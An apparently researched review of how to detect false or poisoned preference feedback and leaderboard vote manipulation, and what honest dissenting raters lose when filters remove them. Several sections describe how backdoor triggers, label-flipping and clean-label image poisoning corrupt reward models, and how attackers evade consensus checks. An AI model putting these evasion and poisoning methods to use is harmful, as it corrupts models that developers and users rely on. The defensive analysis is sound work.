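For each comparison, d is the score of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one. The weight κ is 1/4 when the model gives both items equal odds, and it falls as the prediction becomes more certain. Suppose two raters each judge three pairs with score gaps of 2, 1 and 0.5, and each disagrees with the consensus once. With κ at 1/4, β is 0.95 for the rater who disagreed on the closest pair and −0.19 for the rater who disagreed on the widest, even though their agreement rates are the same.

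In tests on real and synthetic data, Shejole and colleagues found that their method beat several others, most clearly when there were many spammers. The method needs no test questions, which suits preference data.

### HodgeRank and loops in the data

Sometimes no set of scores can fit the comparisons well. HodgeRank, a method from 2011, measures how much of the data a single ranking can explain. It finds the scores that minimise

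Σ ( s(i) − s(j) − y(i, j) )²

where y(i, j) is the recorded margin of item i over item j. Whatever remains after this fit consists of loops.

Suppose A has beaten B by 70 votes to 30, B has beaten C by 70 to 30, and A has beaten C by 60 to 40. The margins, as shares of the votes on each pair, are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A's lead over C is much too small given A's lead over B and B's lead over C. The best-fitting scores are 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C, which predict margins of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The remainder is a loop, with an extra 0.2 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. The scores account for two thirds of the sum of squared margins and the loop for one third.

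HodgeRank separates loops of three items from longer loops, which can arise because nobody has compared some of the pairs. A large loop component is a sign of serious conflict that the ranking hides, but it does not show who caused the conflict. Errors, attacks and honest raters with different priorities can all create loops.

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, trace the loops to individual raters. They model each answer as the sum of the difference between the two items' common scores, the rater's own departure from those scores, the rater's bias towards one side of the screen, and noise. They first fit the common ranking alone, then gradually add personal terms, starting with raters who depart furthest from that ranking and have enough votes to make the departure credible. They stop when further terms no longer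 help to predict votes held back for testing.

Allowing for these differences reduced the average prediction error by 22% on a dataset in which 94 volunteers made 14,011 judgements about which of two people looked older. The error fell by 37% on a set of image-quality judgements and by 12% on a comparison of universities. The method therefore finds real patterns in how people depart from the consensus, but it can't show whether a departure is a fault.

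The age data contain an example of each possibility. One volunteer's ranking was close to the reverse of the common one, and Xu and colleagues call this person an adversarial voter who should be removed. Another volunteer also departed widely from the common ranking, but correctly judged a 51-year-old to be older than a 46-year-old, a pair the common ranking had reversed. The researchers could recognise the second volunteer's good judgement because they knew the true ages.

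### Limiting false accusations

An operator who tests many raters will flag some honest ones by chance. Suppose a platform has 100,000 honest raters and 200 attackers and flags anyone with a p-value below 0.01. Even if it catches all the attackers, it also flags about 1,000 honest raters, so about 83% of the people it flags are honest. Statisticians call the expected value of this share the false discovery rate.

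In *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016), Xu, Xiong and colleagues control this rate when looking for raters who favour one side of the screen. Crowd-BT is poorly suited to the task. As *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) points out, it gives these raters an η near 0.5 and so treats them as random, although some of them choose carefully when the difference is clear. The 2016 method uses the model

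answer = s(left) − s(right) + γ + noise

where γ is the rater's pull towards the left. If the platform places items at random, a careful rater has a γ of zero.

The hard part is deciding how large an estimated γ must be before the operator flags the rater. The method creates an artificial counterpart, or knockoff, for each rater's γ. A knockoff has the same statistical relationships with the rest of the model as the real term, but no effect on the answers. The fit starts with every bias at zero and adds whichever real or artificial terms best explain the answers, one at a time. A biased rater's real term should enter well before its knockoff, while for an unbiased rater either is equally likely to enter first.

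The number of knockoffs that beat their real counterparts therefore gives an estimate of how many unbiased raters have been flagged. Suppose 20 real terms beat their knockoffs by at least the cut-off, and two knockoffs beat their real terms by at least as much. About two of the 20 flagged raters are probably unbiased, which is a false discovery rate of 10%. The operator chooses the highest acceptable rate, without having to guess how many raters are biased, and the method uses the loosest cut-off that stays within that rate.

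Xu and colleagues simulated 150 raters, 50 of them biased, and set the limit on the false discovery rate at 10%. In each setting, the method found at least 48 of the 50 on average, and the actual rate was between 9.5% and 12.6%. The rate can slightly exceed the limit because the strict guarantee applies to a more cautious variant of the cut-off.

On real data, the method flagged 17 of the 94 volunteers who judged ages, 6 of the 346 people who judged reading difficulty, and 36 of the 340 who compared universities. The researchers couldn't measure the false discovery rate on these data because nobody knew which raters were really biased. On the age data, correcting for the flagged raters brought the order of several closely placed faces nearer to their true ages. In one set of image-quality judgements, 13 of the 20 flagged raters had clicked the left side every time, partly because the platform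 had selected the left button by default.

This test looks for a fault unrelated to taste, but it still relies on the consensus. Two people in the reading data each clicked left six times out of six, and the method flagged only the one who had matched the overall ranking on three of the six pairs. The other had matched it on five. This is weak evidence against the flagged rater, because an honest rater who agrees with the ranking 75% of the time would match it on three or fewer of six pairs about 17% of the time.

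### A reward model in place of other raters

If a dataset has only one judgement per pair and doesn't record who made it, a reward model's predictions can substitute for other raters' judgements. The model learns from the whole dataset, so its prediction for a pair reflects the judgements on similar pairs. The operator uses the model's scores to calculate the surprise of each label, then removes or reverses the labels that conflict most with the scores.

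A reward model trained on a false label may partly learn it, which makes the label look less surprising. Operators can reduce this problem by training several models on different parts of the data and checking each pair only with models that have not seen it. Agreement among the models also indicates how firm the substitute consensus is. The label conflicts with a clear prediction if all five models in a panel prefer the rejected answer, but not if they split three to two. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) measures disagreement within a panel by the standard deviation of its members' scores, but uses this measure to find unusual answers that reward models can't score reliably, not to find false labels.

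*RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels in Anthropic's HH collection and reversed the 25% of labels that the model contradicted. The same procedure reversed 20% of the labels in TL;DR, a collection of comparisons between summaries. Models trained by DPO on the altered labels beat the starting model in 55.7% of comparisons for HH and 60.2% for TL;DR, and both did better than models trained on the original labels. The paper concludes that the reversals corrected more errors than they introduced.

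The result is good evidence that the altered labels were more useful for training, but weaker evidence that the original labels were wrong, because reversing all the labels that a model can't predict makes a dataset more consistent whether or not they were errors. The study then used the altered labels as the correct answers in its other experiments, which therefore counted a human judgement that contradicted the reward model as a mistake. The share of labels classed as noise also depends on the method. The optimal-transport estimate described earlier classed 39% of the labels in HH as noise, compared with the 25% reversed here.

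*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the probability that each pair's label has been reversed, using features such as answer length. This probability corresponds to 1 − η in Crowd-BT, but applies to a pair instead of a rater. Ordinary DPO deteriorated quickly as the share of reversed labels rose, while the new method kept its performance and gave clearly higher probabilities to the reversed pairs than to the others. The researchers could check the results against a known pattern of reversals, but an attacker's choices may not follow any pattern that the method can learn.

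*Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares 13 such filters, which identify suspect labels using language models as judges, reward models or simpler rules. *SAFER* (2025) instead looks for interpretable features inside a reward model and uses them to decide which training pairs to alter. It describes earlier filters as relying mainly on rules of thumb or panels of models.

Developers designed most of these filters for ordinary noise, which is far more common than the poisoning in the attacks described earlier. Suppose an attacker reverses 0.5% of the labels and a filter removes 25%. Even if the filter catches every poisoned label, 98% of the labels it removes were not poisoned. The filter could still be a good defence, because the attack would fail, but a flag from it is almost no evidence that anyone attacked the dataset.

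### One ranking, shared by most raters

All these detectors assume that most feedback is honest and that honest raters share one ranking, apart from random noise, but their formulas can't establish this. Reversing the sign of every Crowd-BT score and replacing every η with 1 − η leaves the probability of each recorded vote unchanged. The model therefore fits the data equally well whether most raters are honest and A is best or most raters are lying and A is worst. Crowd-BT normally reaches the first solution because its starting values treat every rater as honest. The model that Shejole and colleagues use has the same symmetry.

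Researchers state the assumption in different ways. Huang, Nasr and colleagues expect honest users to have similar preferences between models. Xu and colleagues assume that most raters follow a common ranking and only a few depart from it. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016), which uses the same kind of reliability score as Crowd-BT, describes the least reliable workers as answering contrary to "the majority (truth)".

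Methods that pool several raters' answers usually also assume that raters err independently. Ibrahim and colleagues call this the key assumption of the standard model for factual labels, in which each person's answer depends only on the true label and that person's own error rates. Sybil accounts following the same instructions violate this assumption, but the model still treats their answers as independent evidence.

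*Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) treats the population's average opinion on questions of taste as the truth, assuming that opinions cluster around a single peak. That is reasonable if people differ mainly in degree. But if they form two groups with opposite tastes, Crowd-BT will assign the smaller group's members an η close to zero and count their sincere votes as support for the majority's ranking.

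## Which attacks pass a consensus check, and what other signals reveal them?

A consensus check finds raters only if their votes conflict with the pooled judgement often enough to stand out. Attackers can avoid detection by voting with the majority whenever their target is not involved, or by asking questions that the target answers better. They can also choose a subject on which nobody else has voted, or control enough accounts to change the consensus. Operators therefore need signals that don't depend on agreement, but few of these have been properly tested.

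### A few false votes among many ordinary ones

On a leaderboard of 129 models, the target appears in about one battle in 65. An attacker who votes 130 times from one account will see it about twice and can vote with the public ranking in the other 128 battles. Suppose the favourite has a 75% chance of winning each battle. Two false votes against favourites raise the likelihood test's statistic T by 4.4 compared with two votes for them, but T has a standard deviation of about 11 over 130 honest votes, so the test cannot reliably detect the false votes.

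*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports experiments consistent with this arithmetic, in which attackers who used the public ranking when the target was absent easily avoided the test.

Such caution reduces the attacker's influence. In simulations by Min and colleagues, an attacker who took part in 20,000 battles and voted like an ordinary user whenever the target was absent raised the target by four or five places, about half as many as an attacker who used every vote to help it. The cautious attacker still raised the target by four places when the operator discarded wins over opponents that had more than a 70% chance of winning.

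Min and colleagues found that when the more aggressive attacker cast about 20% of its votes as a normal user would, the likelihood test's detection rate fell to 20%, while the attacker's gain in rank shrank by less than 15%. The 70% filter, which screens votes instead of users, removes only part of this attacker's gain.

An attacker who splits votes among several accounts leaves a shorter record for each one, which weakens any test of individual users. Huang, Nasr and colleagues therefore judge a detector by how many malicious votes one account can cast before the detector flags it. They consider it almost impossible to stop an attacker with unlimited resources, who could hire many people to cast legitimate-looking votes.

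### Sincere votes on chosen questions

In strategic prompting, every vote can be sincere. Fleisig and colleagues found that the tactic could change a model's rank with as few as 500 added prompts. Adding up to 10,000 prompts in Croatian raised one model from 38th place to 23rd, and adding up to 10,000 in Scots raised another from 46th to 32nd. If the operator showed the same answers to other readers of Croatian, most would presumably confirm the votes.

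A check against the overall leaderboard might still flag the attacker's votes, because a model in 38th place would be beating models far above it. But it would also flag the votes of honest Croatian speakers. An operator could avoid that by fitting a separate consensus for Croatian prompts, and the attacker's votes would then look normal too. The suspicious feature is the number of Croatian prompts, which a sudden influx of real Croatian users would also increase.

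Fleisig and colleagues also point out that if developers later reuse the leaderboard's prompts to test new models, those tests will favour models similar to the target.

### Poison with no honest judgement beside it

Honest raters never judge prompts that contain a backdoor's trigger, so the poisoned pairs have no honest judgements to conflict with. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested whether filters could find such pairs in the training data without a second opinion on each one. They tried three ideas from research on image classifiers:

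- Spectral filtering looks for examples that stand apart in the model's last layer, where a backdoor in an image classifier usually leaves a strong mark. In the language models, the poisoned and clean pairs did not separate, even with 5% of the data poisoned.
- Gradient clustering groups examples by how they would change the model. The clusters that consisted mainly of poisoned pairs contained only one to five pairs each, so removing them would have made little difference.
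- Loss filtering removes the examples that the trained model finds most surprising. Removing the top 10% missed most of the poison, whichever way the attacker had chosen the pairs.

The third filter is a consensus check that uses the trained model in place of other raters. It probably failed because the model had learned from the poisoned pairs that the trigger reverses the preference, so its predictions matched those pairs' labels. Training the checking model on a different part of the dataset would not solve this if that part contained the same trigger.

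Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried removing the least surprising pairs. This caught about 60% of the poison when the attacker had selected pairs by their score gap, but it worked poorly against the other two kinds of selection. Even in the successful case, the data would not have been safe, because a 5% attack would leave poison equal to 2% of the original dataset, and the same kind of poison was effective at 0.5%. The filter also removes the pairs that the model has learned best, many of which are honest.

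*DPOison-VL* describes an attack that alters images but keeps even the labels correct. The trained model then gives wrong answers about other, unaltered images. With poisoned pairs equal to 2% of the clean data, a small model called 98% of red traffic lights green, while an attack that reversed labels instead succeeded 98.5% of the time. The two attacks' success rates were also within about four percentage points of each other in the other two tasks, misidentifying a person and a car's colour, so the attacker lost little effectiveness by keeping the labels correct.

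The researchers tested three filters that look for unusual images. Each filter used CLIP, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. The table shows the share of poisoned images that each filter removed when it used the larger of two CLIP versions, averaged over the car and traffic-light tasks.

| Filter | Poison found when removing 5% of the data | Poison found when removing 10% |
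|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 5% | 10% |
| SLOF (compares an image's surroundings with those of its neighbours) | 4.88% | 12.93% |
| DAO (also allows for the local complexity of the data) | 0.33% | 0.98% |
| k-Distance (measures the distance to nearby images) | 0% | 0.33% |

The best filter was close to random, and the other two were much worse. Those two rated the poisoned images as more ordinary than the clean ones, so filtering with them would slightly raise the share of poison in the remaining data.

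Compressing the altered images before training largely stopped the attack on car colours, but the identity attack still worked, and so did the traffic-light attack when it used more poisoned images. The attack's main weakness is that the attacker needs the weights of the model the developer will train. When the researchers reused images made for one model to attack three others, the success rate fell to between 12.5% and 59%.

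### A bloc large enough to move the consensus

Suppose 100 honest people compare two products and 75 choose A. The seller of B then casts 60 votes for B from 60 accounts, so B leads 85 to 75. All the seller's accounts now agree with the consensus, and three quarters of the honest raters disagree with it. The seller didn't have to outnumber the honest raters, only to cast more votes than A's honest margin of 50. If the honest votes had split 55 to 45, 11 accounts would have been enough.

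Estimating reliability and scores together can make this worse. Crowd-BT gives each rater a reliability score, which normally starts high for everyone. If the same accounts outvote the honest raters on many pairs, the first fit favours those accounts' products. Crowd-BT then raises the accounts' reliability scores and lowers those of the honest raters, which gives the false votes more weight in the next fit.

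An operator can protect established items by judging new votes only against scores fitted to earlier ones, as the filter that Min and colleagues tested does. This can't protect a new product or model, which has no earlier votes. It may also fail against a patient attacker, because votes that pass the filter become part of the history used to judge later ones. The argument for this second weakness rests on arithmetic rather than experiments, because Min and colleagues judged every vote by scores from before the attack and did not measure how far a bloc could shift the reference scores over time.

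### Repeated votes, timing and linked accounts

The simplest behavioural signal is repetition. An attacker who acts only when the target appears will abstain in many battles in a row. Min and colleagues simulated a rule that discards a user's next 200 votes after a long run of identical choices, counting abstentions as choices. Even when the rule required 100 identical choices in a row, it removed 80% of this attacker's gain in rank. But an attacker who varies those choices avoids the rule. The 80% figure also doesn't measure how many honest visitors would trigger the rule, and some may do so by reading many answers without voting.

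Other measures make each account or vote more expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues write the cost of an attack as

cost = (accounts × price per account) + (actions × price per action) + cost of the classifier

where an action is a vote or a battle, and the classifier is the program that recognises the target's answers. They estimate that the classifier costs $440, which is almost the whole cost if the site has no defences. Logins raise the price of an account, limits on each account raise the number of accounts needed, and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop bots) raise the price of an action.

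They also suggest ignoring or reducing the weight of votes on prompts that have been used before. An attacker would then have to train the classifier on a new prompt each time, at about $2.20. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 206,000 battles in their simulation, so the training would cost about $450,000. That figure is probably much too high, because the classifier that Min and colleagues built could recognise models from their answers to prompts it had not been trained on, and their attack still worked with such prompts. Strategic prompting would avoid the training cost entirely, since it needs no classifier.

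These measures affect honest users too. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest limiting each account to, for example, the median number of actions by honest users, but about half of those users would want to do more. They also warn that people may use the site differently once they have to log in. A rule against repeated prompts would discount the votes of people who ask common questions.

Timing and links between accounts could expose a bloc even if its votes match the consensus. Its accounts might vote in bursts, share a device or network address, or have been created on the same day. But honest students at one university may also share a network, and a popular post can send thousands of honest visitors to a site within an hour. Huang, Nasr and colleagues recommend login systems that ask for further proof of identity when a user's behaviour looks risky. Their experiments test only voting patterns,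 so they do not measure how many fake accounts timing or links would catch, or how many honest people would be flagged.

### Publishing a leaderboard with errors

The noisy leaderboard that Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose can expose people who copy the published scores, but at a cost in accuracy. A rough calculation shows how steep this trade-off is. Take a copier who votes on closely matched pairs with the probabilities that the published scores imply. Let δ be the error in the published gap between two models. On average, each vote then adds about

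δ² / 8

to the logarithm of Λ, the ratio that compares how well the votes fit the published and the true scores. If the gaps are wrong by 100 points on Arena's scale, δ is 0.58, and the evidence against the copier reaches 100 to 1 after about 110 votes. If they are wrong by only 10 points, it takes about 11,000 votes. With more than a hundred models on the list, neighbours are often only a few points apart. Errors of 100 points would therefore scramble the order, while errors small enough to preserve it would expose only very active accounts.

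This test should be fairer than an agreement rate to people with unusual tastes. The errors are random, so an honest dissenter has no particular reason to share them. Someone who dislikes most popular models may fit both sets of scores badly, but that alone does not raise the ratio between them. The test misses attackers who don't rely on the published scores, including those who judge answers honestly whenever the target is absent.

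### Votes that always help one model

Fleisig and colleagues propose looking for users whose votes always improve the same model's position. An honest user's votes on other models should sometimes help that model and sometimes hurt it. This check could catch an attacker whose votes mostly agree with the consensus but consistently benefit one model. They did not test it, so its error rates are unknown.

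If each honest vote is equally likely to help or hurt a given model, the chance that 20 votes in a row all help it is about one in a million. A site with 100,000 honest users and 129 models has 12.9 million user-model pairs, so about 12 would show this pattern by chance. With 40 votes per user, practically none would. The check could therefore be reliable for active users who manipulate every vote.

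The check is much weaker if the attacker manipulates only half of the votes. About 30 of 40 votes would then help the target, and about one honest user in 900 would reach that number by chance. Checking a single suspected model would flag about 110 honest users, and checking all 129 models would produce about 14,000 chance matches. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that the check would be less effective against partly manipulated records and votes spread over many people. It would also miss attackers who vote normally whenever the target is absent.

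### Features inside a reward model

A reward model represents each answer internally as thousands of numbers, called activations, and each number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates the activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often work out what a feature represents, such as a refusal to help with a harmful request.

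*SAFER* uses these features to find doubtful training pairs. The researchers kept 32 of 16,384 features, choosing ones that differed strongly between preferred and rejected answers and that GPT-4o rated as clearly related to safety. They then scored about 102,000 pairs by how much safer the preferred answer looked than the rejected one. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% and retraining raised a one-billion-parameter reward model's score on a safety test from 92.3 to 94.2, and a three-billion-parameter model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing pairs chosen by the reward model's own scores raised the smaller model's result by only about half a point and slightly lowered the larger one's.

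Removing more than 4% produced smaller gains. The researchers attribute this to larger cuts also removing rare but informative borderline cases. The method does not measure agreement between raters, but it relies on GPT-4o's standard of safety, so it could discard the judgements of a sincere rater whose standard differs.

The researchers did not test whether the method could find injected feedback, but they used the same scores to design an attack. Reversing the highest-scoring 0.5% of the labels cut the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 83.1 and barely changed its general conversation score. Reversing a label also reverses the sign of the pair's score, so these pairs should move to the bottom of the list, where the filter would remove them. The filter may not catch them in practice, because the operator would have to learn the features from a reward model already trained on the poisoned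 data.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to detect triggers at inference time. For a reward model trained with 10% poisoned examples, a small classifier using the autoencoder features distinguished inputs with the trigger from ordinary inputs with 92.7% accuracy on Anthropic's harmlessness data. The same kind of classifier reached only 54.3% using the raw activations, little better than guessing.

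That accuracy would still produce many false alarms if triggers were rare. If one input in 1,000 contained a trigger and the classifier wrongly flagged 7.3% of ordinary inputs, there would be about 73 false alarms for each trigger. A false alarm need not do much harm, however, because the operator can correct the reward model's score instead of rejecting the input. Suppressing the features most activated by the trigger restored the right preference in 95% of triggered cases and preserved it in 96% of ordinary ones, without retraining the reward model.

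The classifier does not identify the poisoned training pairs or the people who supplied them. But the features also pointed to the trigger word, and an operator who knew that word could search the training data for it. The researchers used labelled examples of inputs with the trigger both to train the classifier and to choose the features to suppress, but an operator who does not yet know that a backdoor exists has no such examples.

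## What is lost when dissenting raters are removed?

Consensus checks miss many careful attackers and also flag honest raters. An operator who removes everyone with an unusual voting record loses sincere votes along with false ones, and most of those sincere votes come from people whose tastes differ from the majority's.

### A majority made unanimous

Suppose 1,000 honest people compare two answers, A and B, and 750 prefer A. A τ filter set at 0.7 discards votes against any item with more than a 70% predicted chance of winning, so it deletes all 250 votes for B. The remaining record is 750 to 0, from which a reader would conclude that nobody prefers B.

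On a leaderboard, the filtered votes join an older record, so the distortion builds up gradually. If the older record is also 750 to 250, A's predicted win rate starts at 75%. Adding the 750 surviving votes makes the record 1,500 to 250, or 86%. After another 1,000 honest votes, filtered the same way, it is 2,250 to 250, or 90%. The raters' preferences haven't changed, but B looks weaker after each round, and the filter keeps deleting the votes that would correct the error.

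A pair that people split 65 to 35 stays below the threshold and keeps all its votes. The filter therefore exaggerates a modest difference in support, since the less popular option keeps its votes if it has 35% of them but loses them all if it has 25%.

### Rare attackers and common dissent

Tests that classify each rater as honest or an attacker also flag more honest people than attackers when attackers are rare. If 1% of a platform's 10,000 raters inject feedback, a test that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 5% of honest people will flag 90 attackers and 495 honest people.

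The 5% is an average, and the rate in one group can be much higher. Suppose 990 of the 9,900 honest raters share a minority taste. If the test flags 396 of them (40%) and 99 of the other 8,910 (1.1%), the overall rate is still 5%, but removing the flagged raters reduces the minority's share of honest raters from 10% to 6.3%.

The operator can choose a stricter threshold. Let p be the probability that a rater with a given record is an attacker. Removing that rater does less harm than keeping them if

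p · (harm of keeping an attacker) > (1 − p) · (harm of removing an honest rater)

The operator can work out p from two quantities. One is q, the share of attackers among all raters. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the record would be if an attacker had produced it than if an honest person had. By Bayes' rule, p / (1 − p) equals the likelihood ratio times q / (1 − q), so the operator should remove the rater if

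likelihood ratio > (harm of removing an honest rater / harm of keeping an attacker) · (1 − q) / q

If keeping an attacker and removing an honest rater do equal harm, and 1% of raters are attackers, removing a rater is justified only if their record is at least 99 times as probable for an attacker as for an honest rater. If 10% are attackers, nine times is enough. If keeping an attacker does ten times as much harm as removing an honest rater, the required ratio is ten times lower.

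The table shows the result of applying this rule to the test above, assuming that honest raters' and attackers' scores follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives the original 90% and 5%.

| Share of attackers | Harm of keeping an attacker, relative to removing an honest rater | Best threshold (standard deviations below the honest average) | Attackers flagged | Honest raters flagged |
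|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 3.03 | 46 of 100 | 12 of 9,900 |
| 1% | 10 | 2.25 | 75 of 100 | 122 of 9,900 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.46 | 93 of 100 | 715 of 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.21 | 762 of 1,000 | 121 of 9,000 |

If 1% of raters are attackers, the original threshold of 1.64 standard deviations is the best choice only if keeping one attacker does about 58 times as much harm as removing one honest rater. That could be true of a backdoor in a widely used model, but it seems implausible for a few extra votes on a leaderboard.

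In practice, the operator has to guess what share of raters are attackers, and the harm of removing an honest rater varies. If 7,500 people share an opinion, removing one does almost no harm, because the others supply the same information. Removing one of 15 does much more. A consensus check gives its worst scores to people whose opinions few others share, so it tends to remove the honest raters whose removal does the most harm.

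### What spam filters remove

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, measured this loss on real data. They needed datasets with many judgements per item, with the spammers identified but their answers kept. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered qualified. The others often lacked either a record of who the spammers were or the spammers' answers.

One was DICES-350, in which 123 people in the United States rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Its creators had marked 19 of the raters as unreliable. The other was a survey of 207 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers used a seven-point scale to answer 16 questions about their experiences, and the survey's creators had marked 40 of the workers as spammers.

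The researchers tested three common ways of scoring raters:

- MACE assumes that every item has one true answer. It estimates each rater's competence, which is the probability that they give that answer instead of following a personal habit such as always clicking "no". Under this model, an answer that differs from the true one can only be spam.
- CrowdTruth scores raters by their agreement with other raters and with the pooled answer. Disagreement counts less on items that divide many people, and agreement with high-scoring raters counts more.
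- Cohen's kappa measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce. The filter averages each rater's kappa with everyone else.

They ranked the raters by each score and removed more and more of them, starting with the lowest-ranked. A rule that labels nobody a spammer is correct for about 85% of the DICES raters and 81% of the survey respondents. On the survey, none of the filters beat that rule at any removal level. On DICES, MACE and kappa beat it when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and did best at 2–4%. CrowdTruth soon fell below it as more raters were removed.

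Filters that identified spammers about equally well differed in how many honest dissenters they removed. CrowdTruth reduced the variety of answers most. On DICES, it also moved the average answer away from the honest raters' average much faster than MACE or kappa did. All three filters eventually distorted the average, and the researchers recommend removing less than 5% of raters.

That limit leaves most of the unreliable raters in place. Five per cent of the DICES raters is six people, so at least 13 of the 19 unreliable raters would remain even if the filter removed only unreliable ones. In the survey, at least 30 of the 40 would remain.

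The filters did poorly partly because they are built on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most of the marked spammers varied their answers about as much as honest raters did, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer almost every time. When the researchers added simulated spammers who clicked at random, all three filters worked well. When the simulated spammers always gave the most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa never did better than removing nobody. MACE found all of these spammers on DICES but failed on the survey, because most survey questions had the same most common answer and MACE treated the spammers' constant answer as correct.

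About 60% of the DICES ratings were "safe". A rater who always clicks "safe" therefore matches a randomly chosen rating about 60% of the time, and can look more reliable than a careful rater who finds half of the conversations unsafe.

The finding about fixed answers is partly circular. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) marked raters as unreliable if, for example, they worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. A rater who clicked at random but at a normal speed might have escaped detection, and the later study would then have counted removing that rater as losing an honest dissenter. Neither dataset contains pairwise comparisons or known attackers, so the 5% limit is a reasonable warning for preference data but not a measured threshold.

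### Which people the filters remove

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues suggest also using other signals, such as the time people take and test questions with known answers. These signals also have drawbacks. In DICES, the majority of raters and the safety experts disagreed on 34% of the conversations, so a rater who always sided with the majority would get about a third of the questions wrong on a test built from the experts' answers.

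Checks can also remove more people from some groups than from others. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024), Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues used CrowdTruth to remove low-scoring raters from two American datasets. One dataset has toxicity ratings for posts from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and the other has judgements of whether comments on cable news videos were offensive. The table shows whom the filter removed and compares the DICES raters before and after the manual check.

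| Data | Check | Group | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity ratings | CrowdTruth | Republicans | 12 of 232 (5.2%) |
| | | Democrats | 3 of 352 (0.9%) |
| | | Independents | 2 of 219 (0.9%) |
| Cable news comments | CrowdTruth | Republicans | 9 of 262 (3.4%) |
| | | Democrats | 8 of 247 (3.2%) |
| | | Independents | 8 of 217 (3.7%) |
| DICES-350 | Speed and constant answers | Men | 14 of 61 (23%) |
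| | | Women | 5 of 62 (8%) |

On the toxicity data, the filter was about six times as likely to remove a Republican rater as any other rater. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. On the cable news comments, the filter removed the three political groups at almost the same rate. The toxicity posts had a median of three raters each, compared with 19 for the cable news comments, so each rater's score depended on fewer other raters. This makes the scores less reliable, but it doesn't explain why the filter removed so many more Republicans than Independents, since the two groups were about the same size.

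Before the filter ran, Republicans agreed with one another on the toxicity data less than Democrats or Independents did. Afterwards they agreed slightly more than either group, and their reliability score had risen from 0.185 to 0.307. The 12 people the filter removed may have been careless, or they may have been Republicans who disagreed with the rest of their party. Removing them would raise agreement in either case, so the increase isn't evidence that the filter improved the data.

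The manual check on DICES removed 17% to 21% of the raters in each of the Black, white, Asian and multiracial groups, but none of the 22 Latine raters. Each group had only 16 to 30 people, too few to conclude much about how removal rates differ by race.

Attention checks, which are questions that test whether people are reading, can also exclude some groups more than others. *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources* found that Black students were more likely to fail at least one check, while gender and age made no significant difference. Excluding the 55 of 407 students who failed therefore altered the makeup of the sample, but it had little effect on the reliability of the study's psychological scales. The reliability of the worry scale, for example, went from 0.931 to 0.935.

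There is little direct evidence about language groups. The closest comes from *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, a survey in which 24% of the people who reached the second attention check failed it. Respondents in Brazil, India and Türkiye often failed the checks, while those in Romania, Uruguay and the United Kingdom failed them much less often. Translation or how the polling companies recruited people could explain some of these differences. People who fail an attention check also do not necessarily hold minority opinions.

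No single group loses the most under every filter. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared individual raters' labels with the majority label in a text-sentiment dataset and found no significant difference by gender or politics. According to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), the same work found that majority labels agreed disproportionately with white raters. Results from another dataset may not carry over, so an operator who knows its raters' backgrounds should count its own removals by group.

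The threat of removal can also change what raters report. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, describes workers who suppress their own judgement and guess what the client wants because they fear losing their pay. A filter cannot recover opinions that raters never report. The agreement rate would rise as workers learned to guess well, and the operator could mistake this for better data.

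### Telling a group's opinion from spam

If the operator knows which group each rater belongs to, it can look for disagreement that follows group lines. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, extend MACE in this way. Their model gives each item a separate true answer for each group, T(group), and gives each rater a competence θ:

P(rater answers a) = θ · [a = T(group)] + (1 − θ) · ξ(a)

The square bracket is 1 if a is the true answer for the rater's group and 0 otherwise. ξ(a) is the chance that this rater picks a when not paying attention. A computer estimates the true answers and the raters' competence together.

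Suppose five people judge whether a comment is offensive. Four from the majority say no, and one from a minority says yes. Each answers attentively with probability θ = 0.9 and otherwise picks either answer with equal probability, so each has a 95% chance of giving their own group's answer. MACE allows only one true answer, so it puts the odds on "no" at 19³, or about 6,900 to 1, and treats the minority rater's vote as spam. NUTMEG infers an answer for each group, giving "no" for the majority and "yes", at odds of 19 to 1, for the minority. If the minority rater's θ were 0.5, those odds would be only 3 to 1.

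Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 raters, 20% of them in the minority, and five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, five standard methods became steadily worse at finding the minority's answers. NUTMEG found most of them and remained accurate for the majority. Its estimates of the raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. But it overestimated disagreement when the groups rarely differed, so it can also report a division that doesn't exist.

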